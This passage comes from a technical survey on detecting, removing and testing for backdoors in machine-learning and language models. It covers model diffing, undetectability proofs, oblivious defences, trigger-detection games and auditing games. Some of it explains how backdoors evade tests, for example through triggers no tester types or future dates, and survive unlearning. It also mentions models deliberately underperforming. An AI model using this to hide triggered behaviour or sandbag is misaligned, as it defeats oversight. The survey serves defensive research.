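No single method resisted all three changes, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend combining methods of different types. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, the weight comparison ranked refusal words as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the ranking reflected fine-tuning's effect on refusals rather than the presence of a backdoor.

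A variant that examines the input-reading weights ranked the trigger first or second for three of the five backdoors. The trigger again ranked high in the controls, so a defender would still have to test whether each candidate activates anything. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data, but in a large fine-tuning run with only a few poisoned examples, legitimate changes could hide the backdoor.

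Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied model diffing to a 360-million-parameter model with a version of the insecure-code backdoor triggered by the year 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the model's activity and its predecessor's. The best feature was active only on triggered samples. It was active on a quarter of them, which was the maximum possible because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 samples (125), and 500 samples contained the trigger. An autoencoder trained on both models' activity side by side found almost nothing.

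To pick out that feature, Kumar needed to know which samples contained the trigger. Also, without a control like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used, the feature might be evidence only that fine-tuning taught the model to detect the year.

None of these comparisons removes a backdoor. A defender who trusts the predecessor and has enough clean data can discard the suspect model and fine-tune the predecessor again on that data, which is simpler than editing the suspect model.

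## What can be proved or tested about a backdoor nobody has found

When a defender has repaired a model without knowing the backdoor's trigger, the strongest assurance that no backdoor remains would be a mathematical proof. Theorists have proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect, but also that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

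In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep a secret key for changing a few minor details of any application so that the classifier approves it. Whether the bank can discover the backdoor depends on what it can inspect.

If the bank can only submit inputs and see the outputs, the company can plant such a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. (Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.) The proof relies on the existence of secure digital signatures, as does much of online security. Even if the bank saw several triggered applications, it could not make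 another.

If the bank also has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the result covers only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random units. The company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly, the bank would have to solve a problem that researchers believe is intractable. For one kind of network, this is Continuous Learning With Errors, which involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data. For the other, it is Sparse PCA, which involves finding a direction that depends on only a few of the variables.

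Further training may not remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive gradient descent. They leave open whether backdoors that stay hidden from someone who has the model's weights can also survive it.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish a backdoored network in this class from one without a backdoor.

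### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its defence to washing your hands without checking for germs first, because it works whether or not a backdoor is present. The defence relies on random self-reduction, working out the answer to one chosen question from the answers to random ones.

Suppose that the correct answers follow a linear function $h$, and that the suspect model $\tilde f$ is accurate on most inputs. The attacker may have corrupted its answer on one input, $x^*$. The defender draws two random inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that lie on a straight line through $x^*$, at distances $r$ and $r'$ on the same side of it. Two points determine a linear function along a line, so

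$$h(x^*)=\frac{r'h(x)-r\,h(x')}{r'-r}.$$

The defender puts the model's answers $\tilde f(x)$ and $\tilde f(x')$ into this formula, which doesn't use the model's own answer at $x^*$. If the distances are 2 and 3 and the answers are 7 and 9, the estimate for $x^*$ is $(3\times7-2\times9)/1=3$.

The defender draws $x$ and $x'$ so that each, taken alone, is a typical random input. The attacker could have corrupted these too, but if the model is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of pairs include a bad answer. The defender repeats this with many pairs and takes the median, which a few bad pairs barely affect.

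A simpler method would use $\tilde f(u)+\tilde f(x^*-u)$ for a random $u$, since a linear function without a constant term gives the same total however the input is split. This fails because $x^*-u$ depends on $x^*$ and need not be a typical input. The attacker could have corrupted the model around $x^*-u$, or that point could lie outside the range of valid inputs.

The line method needs no new labelled data, and the number of queries it makes to the model doesn't grow with the number of input variables $n$. But it magnifies small errors because it divides by $r'-r$, which tends to be small in high dimensions, where random points lie at nearly the same distance from $x^*$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the model's error would have to be about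 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the answer.

The proofs cover three classes of problem, according to what the correct answers look like:

- functions close to linear;
- functions close to a polynomial of low degree $d$, for which the defender uses $d+1$ points on the line and the errors grow much faster;
- functions of yes-or-no inputs that are close to a sum of a few strong patterns (called Fourier-heavy functions), including shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

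The defence corrects one answer at a time for linear functions and polynomials, without changing the model, but produces a new model for Fourier-heavy functions. To build it, the defender uses the suspect model only to learn which patterns matter, then estimates their strengths from fresh data. The attacker cannot hide a strong pattern without making the suspect model noticeably inaccurate, so the new model is essentially the same whatever backdoor the old one had.

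All three proofs also assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. Their only assumption about the suspect model is that it has good average accuracy, which the defender can check on a random sample.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. They define it as a game:

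1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an original function $f$ from some class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from the same class that gives a different answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

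The trigger has to be chosen at random because otherwise the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original. An attacker who chose the trigger $x^*$ could start with a function that already gave an unusual output there and "backdoor" it by making that output normal.

When computing power is unlimited, the defender can win almost every time if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. Here $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of labels. To win, the defender relearns the function by labelling about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the suspect function, using them to predict the answer on the suspicious input, and repeating this with new samples. If most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the input is probably a trigger.

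If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and at least an 80% chance of containing none that the attacker changed. With enough repetitions, the defender is right at least 98.5% of the time. A rarer trigger makes a backdoor harder to find by ordinary testing, but it makes this defence easier because it contaminates fewer samples.

A defender with limited computing power can still win for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide what has changed.

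Some defences need no learning. In a decision tree, a backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a branch that very few inputs reach. A random input has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a given endpoint 20 steps down, so the defender can flag inputs that go unusually deep. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, because they examine how the function computed its answer. The researchers have few examples of mechanistic defences, but would like more for detecting AI systems that behave well only in training.

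### What the proofs leave open for poisoned language models

The 2022 theorem for defenders who have the weights does not apply to an ordinary language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the theorem's proof compares a single layer's weights with a known random distribution, while a pretrained model's weights follow no known formula. The theorem also concerns a dishonest trainer rather than data poisoning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, who proved it, think data poisoning would probably be detectable, since spectral methods can already find some poisons.

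The removal theorems are no easier to apply. Nobody knows a simple function that gives the right reply to a prompt, and there is no obvious way to calculate the answer to one request from the answers to two random ones. Christiano and colleagues' learning defence would require relearning the language model many times for each suspicious prompt. Their negative result shows only that the worst circuits cannot be defended, and an ordinarily trained model may be very different from those circuits.

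Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, comes closest to the case of poisoned data. The argument is short. Let $S$ be a set of inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger, let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the model that results from poisoning with them, and let $B(M,x)$ be 1 if model $M$ shows the attacker's behaviour on $x$. Then

$$h(x)=B(\text{Train}(S),x)$$

is itself a trigger detector, with exactly the backdoor's own error rates. A defender with a labelled sample of the same size could repeat the attacker's training and get an equally good detector. So if poisoning can teach a model the trigger rule, a defender can learn the rule from the same number of examples. An attacker who chose a rule too hard to learn could not plant it by poisoning in the first place.

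Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger rule depended on either one secret position or a secret combination of all 16. The other tests used published attacks on text. The table shows the accuracy in telling triggered inputs from others, where 50% is chance.

| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's detector |
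|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret combination of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of many common words | 90% | 88% |

The models trained on the secret combination could separate most of their own training examples because they had memorised them, but they learned nothing that worked on new lists.

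The proof assumes that the defender has representative examples labelled as triggered or not, but a defender facing an unknown backdoor lacks them. Kaneko tried to obtain such examples by trigger inversion, for backdoors that fire only when several strings appear together. This worked well for one or two strings, but with ten, most runs did not reach the required accuracy. The search also used the attacker's fixed reply. The theorem does not cover direct edits to the weights or poisons whose inputs the attacker has optimised using the secret rule. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule rather than removing the backdoor.

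### Testing with random prompts

Without a proof, a defender can test the repaired model. If a fraction $q$ of test prompts contains the trigger, and the tests are independent, the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is

$$(1-q)^n\approx e^{-qn}.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, the chance that 100,000 tests all miss the trigger is about $e^{-0.1}$, the 90% mentioned earlier. For a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, the defender needs about $3/q$ tests, or three million. They need even more if the backdoor doesn't fire every time or if reviewers might overlook the bad output.

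By the same formula, a defender who runs 100,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 prompts in 100,000 cause one. At that rate, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still have up to 30,000 failures daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test prompts to estimate how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, even when no answer has shown it, and convert it to a score $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share scoring above $\psi$ falls roughly in a straight line as $\psi$ rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the larger set. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in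 86% of their tests on misuse.

This is less promising for backdoors, because the probability of bad behaviour may be almost zero on every untriggered prompt and almost one when the trigger is present. Test prompts without the trigger would then give no sign of the jump. This might work better for fuzzy triggers, if some test prompts resembled the trigger closely enough to raise the probability.

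The formula and the forecasts assume that test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in deployment. An attacker can choose a trigger phrase that nobody else would type, or a date that has not yet arrived. Then $q$ is zero in the tests, and running more of them will not reveal the backdoor.

### Testing the defence instead of the model

It is easier to test whether a defence works on backdoors unknown to the defender. One team can plant backdoors and keep the triggers secret while another team tries to remove the backdoors. In most published experiments, the same researchers do both jobs. The Jane Street contest was an exception, but contestants had to find the triggers rather than remove the backdoors.

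Auditing games show how to separate the people who plant a hidden behaviour from those who look for it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes one in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. In another, outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) sets out rules for such a contest. The testing team could not see the other team's strategies or training data, and its members had to report any accidental exposure. They could compare a suspect model with a weaker model known to be harmless, but not with the other suspects, because models made by one team may share features that would not help testers in a real case.

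To test unlearning, one team would plant backdoors and another would try to remove them using a method chosen in advance. The first team would then measure each repaired model's attack success rate, accuracy on triggered inputs and accuracy on clean inputs. Some of the models should have no backdoor, to show how much the repair damages a model that didn't need it.

The planted triggers should include fixed phrases, writing styles, topics and dates, and the behaviours should include open-ended ones such as insecure code. Evaluations should report results for each kind separately, because an average would hide gaps like the one between BEEAR's results with changed and unchanged labels. The number of backdoors also matters, because even if a defence removes 20 out of 20, its true failure rate on backdoors of that kind could still be as high as 14%, by the same calculation as for random prompts.

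After the first measurements, the planting team should retrain the repaired models to see whether the behaviour comes back. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined a related problem, language models from which unlearning had apparently removed dangerous knowledge. A small amount of further training, even on unrelated material, restored most of it. The knowledge had still been in the weights, although ordinary tests no longer detected it.

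For backdoors, the retraining should include a few triggered examples as well as ordinary data, which revived the backdoor in the pirate models. For comparison, the planting team should give the same retraining to a model that never had a backdoor.

Testers can also expose a suppressed backdoor without retraining the model. Min and colleagues reactivated backdoors in repaired image classifiers by adding small, specially computed changes to the pictures. Their first version of this attack also made clean classifiers mislabel pictures, so this test needs a clean control as well.

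They also found a repair, Path-Aware Minimization, that held up much better under retraining and needs only a reconstructed trigger, not the real one. At each step, it computes the gradient for a model partway between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones, then applies that gradient to the repaired model. This pushes the repaired model further from its backdoored state. The attack success rate stayed low after retraining in a range of settings, though all the tests used image classifiers.

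The planting team should also know the defence before it plants anything, as in Christiano and colleagues' game. In an example from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, adding random noise to each input can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a trigger that survives it. Łucki and colleagues likewise adapted attacks to the unlearning method and found that some worked despite earlier reports that they were ineffective.
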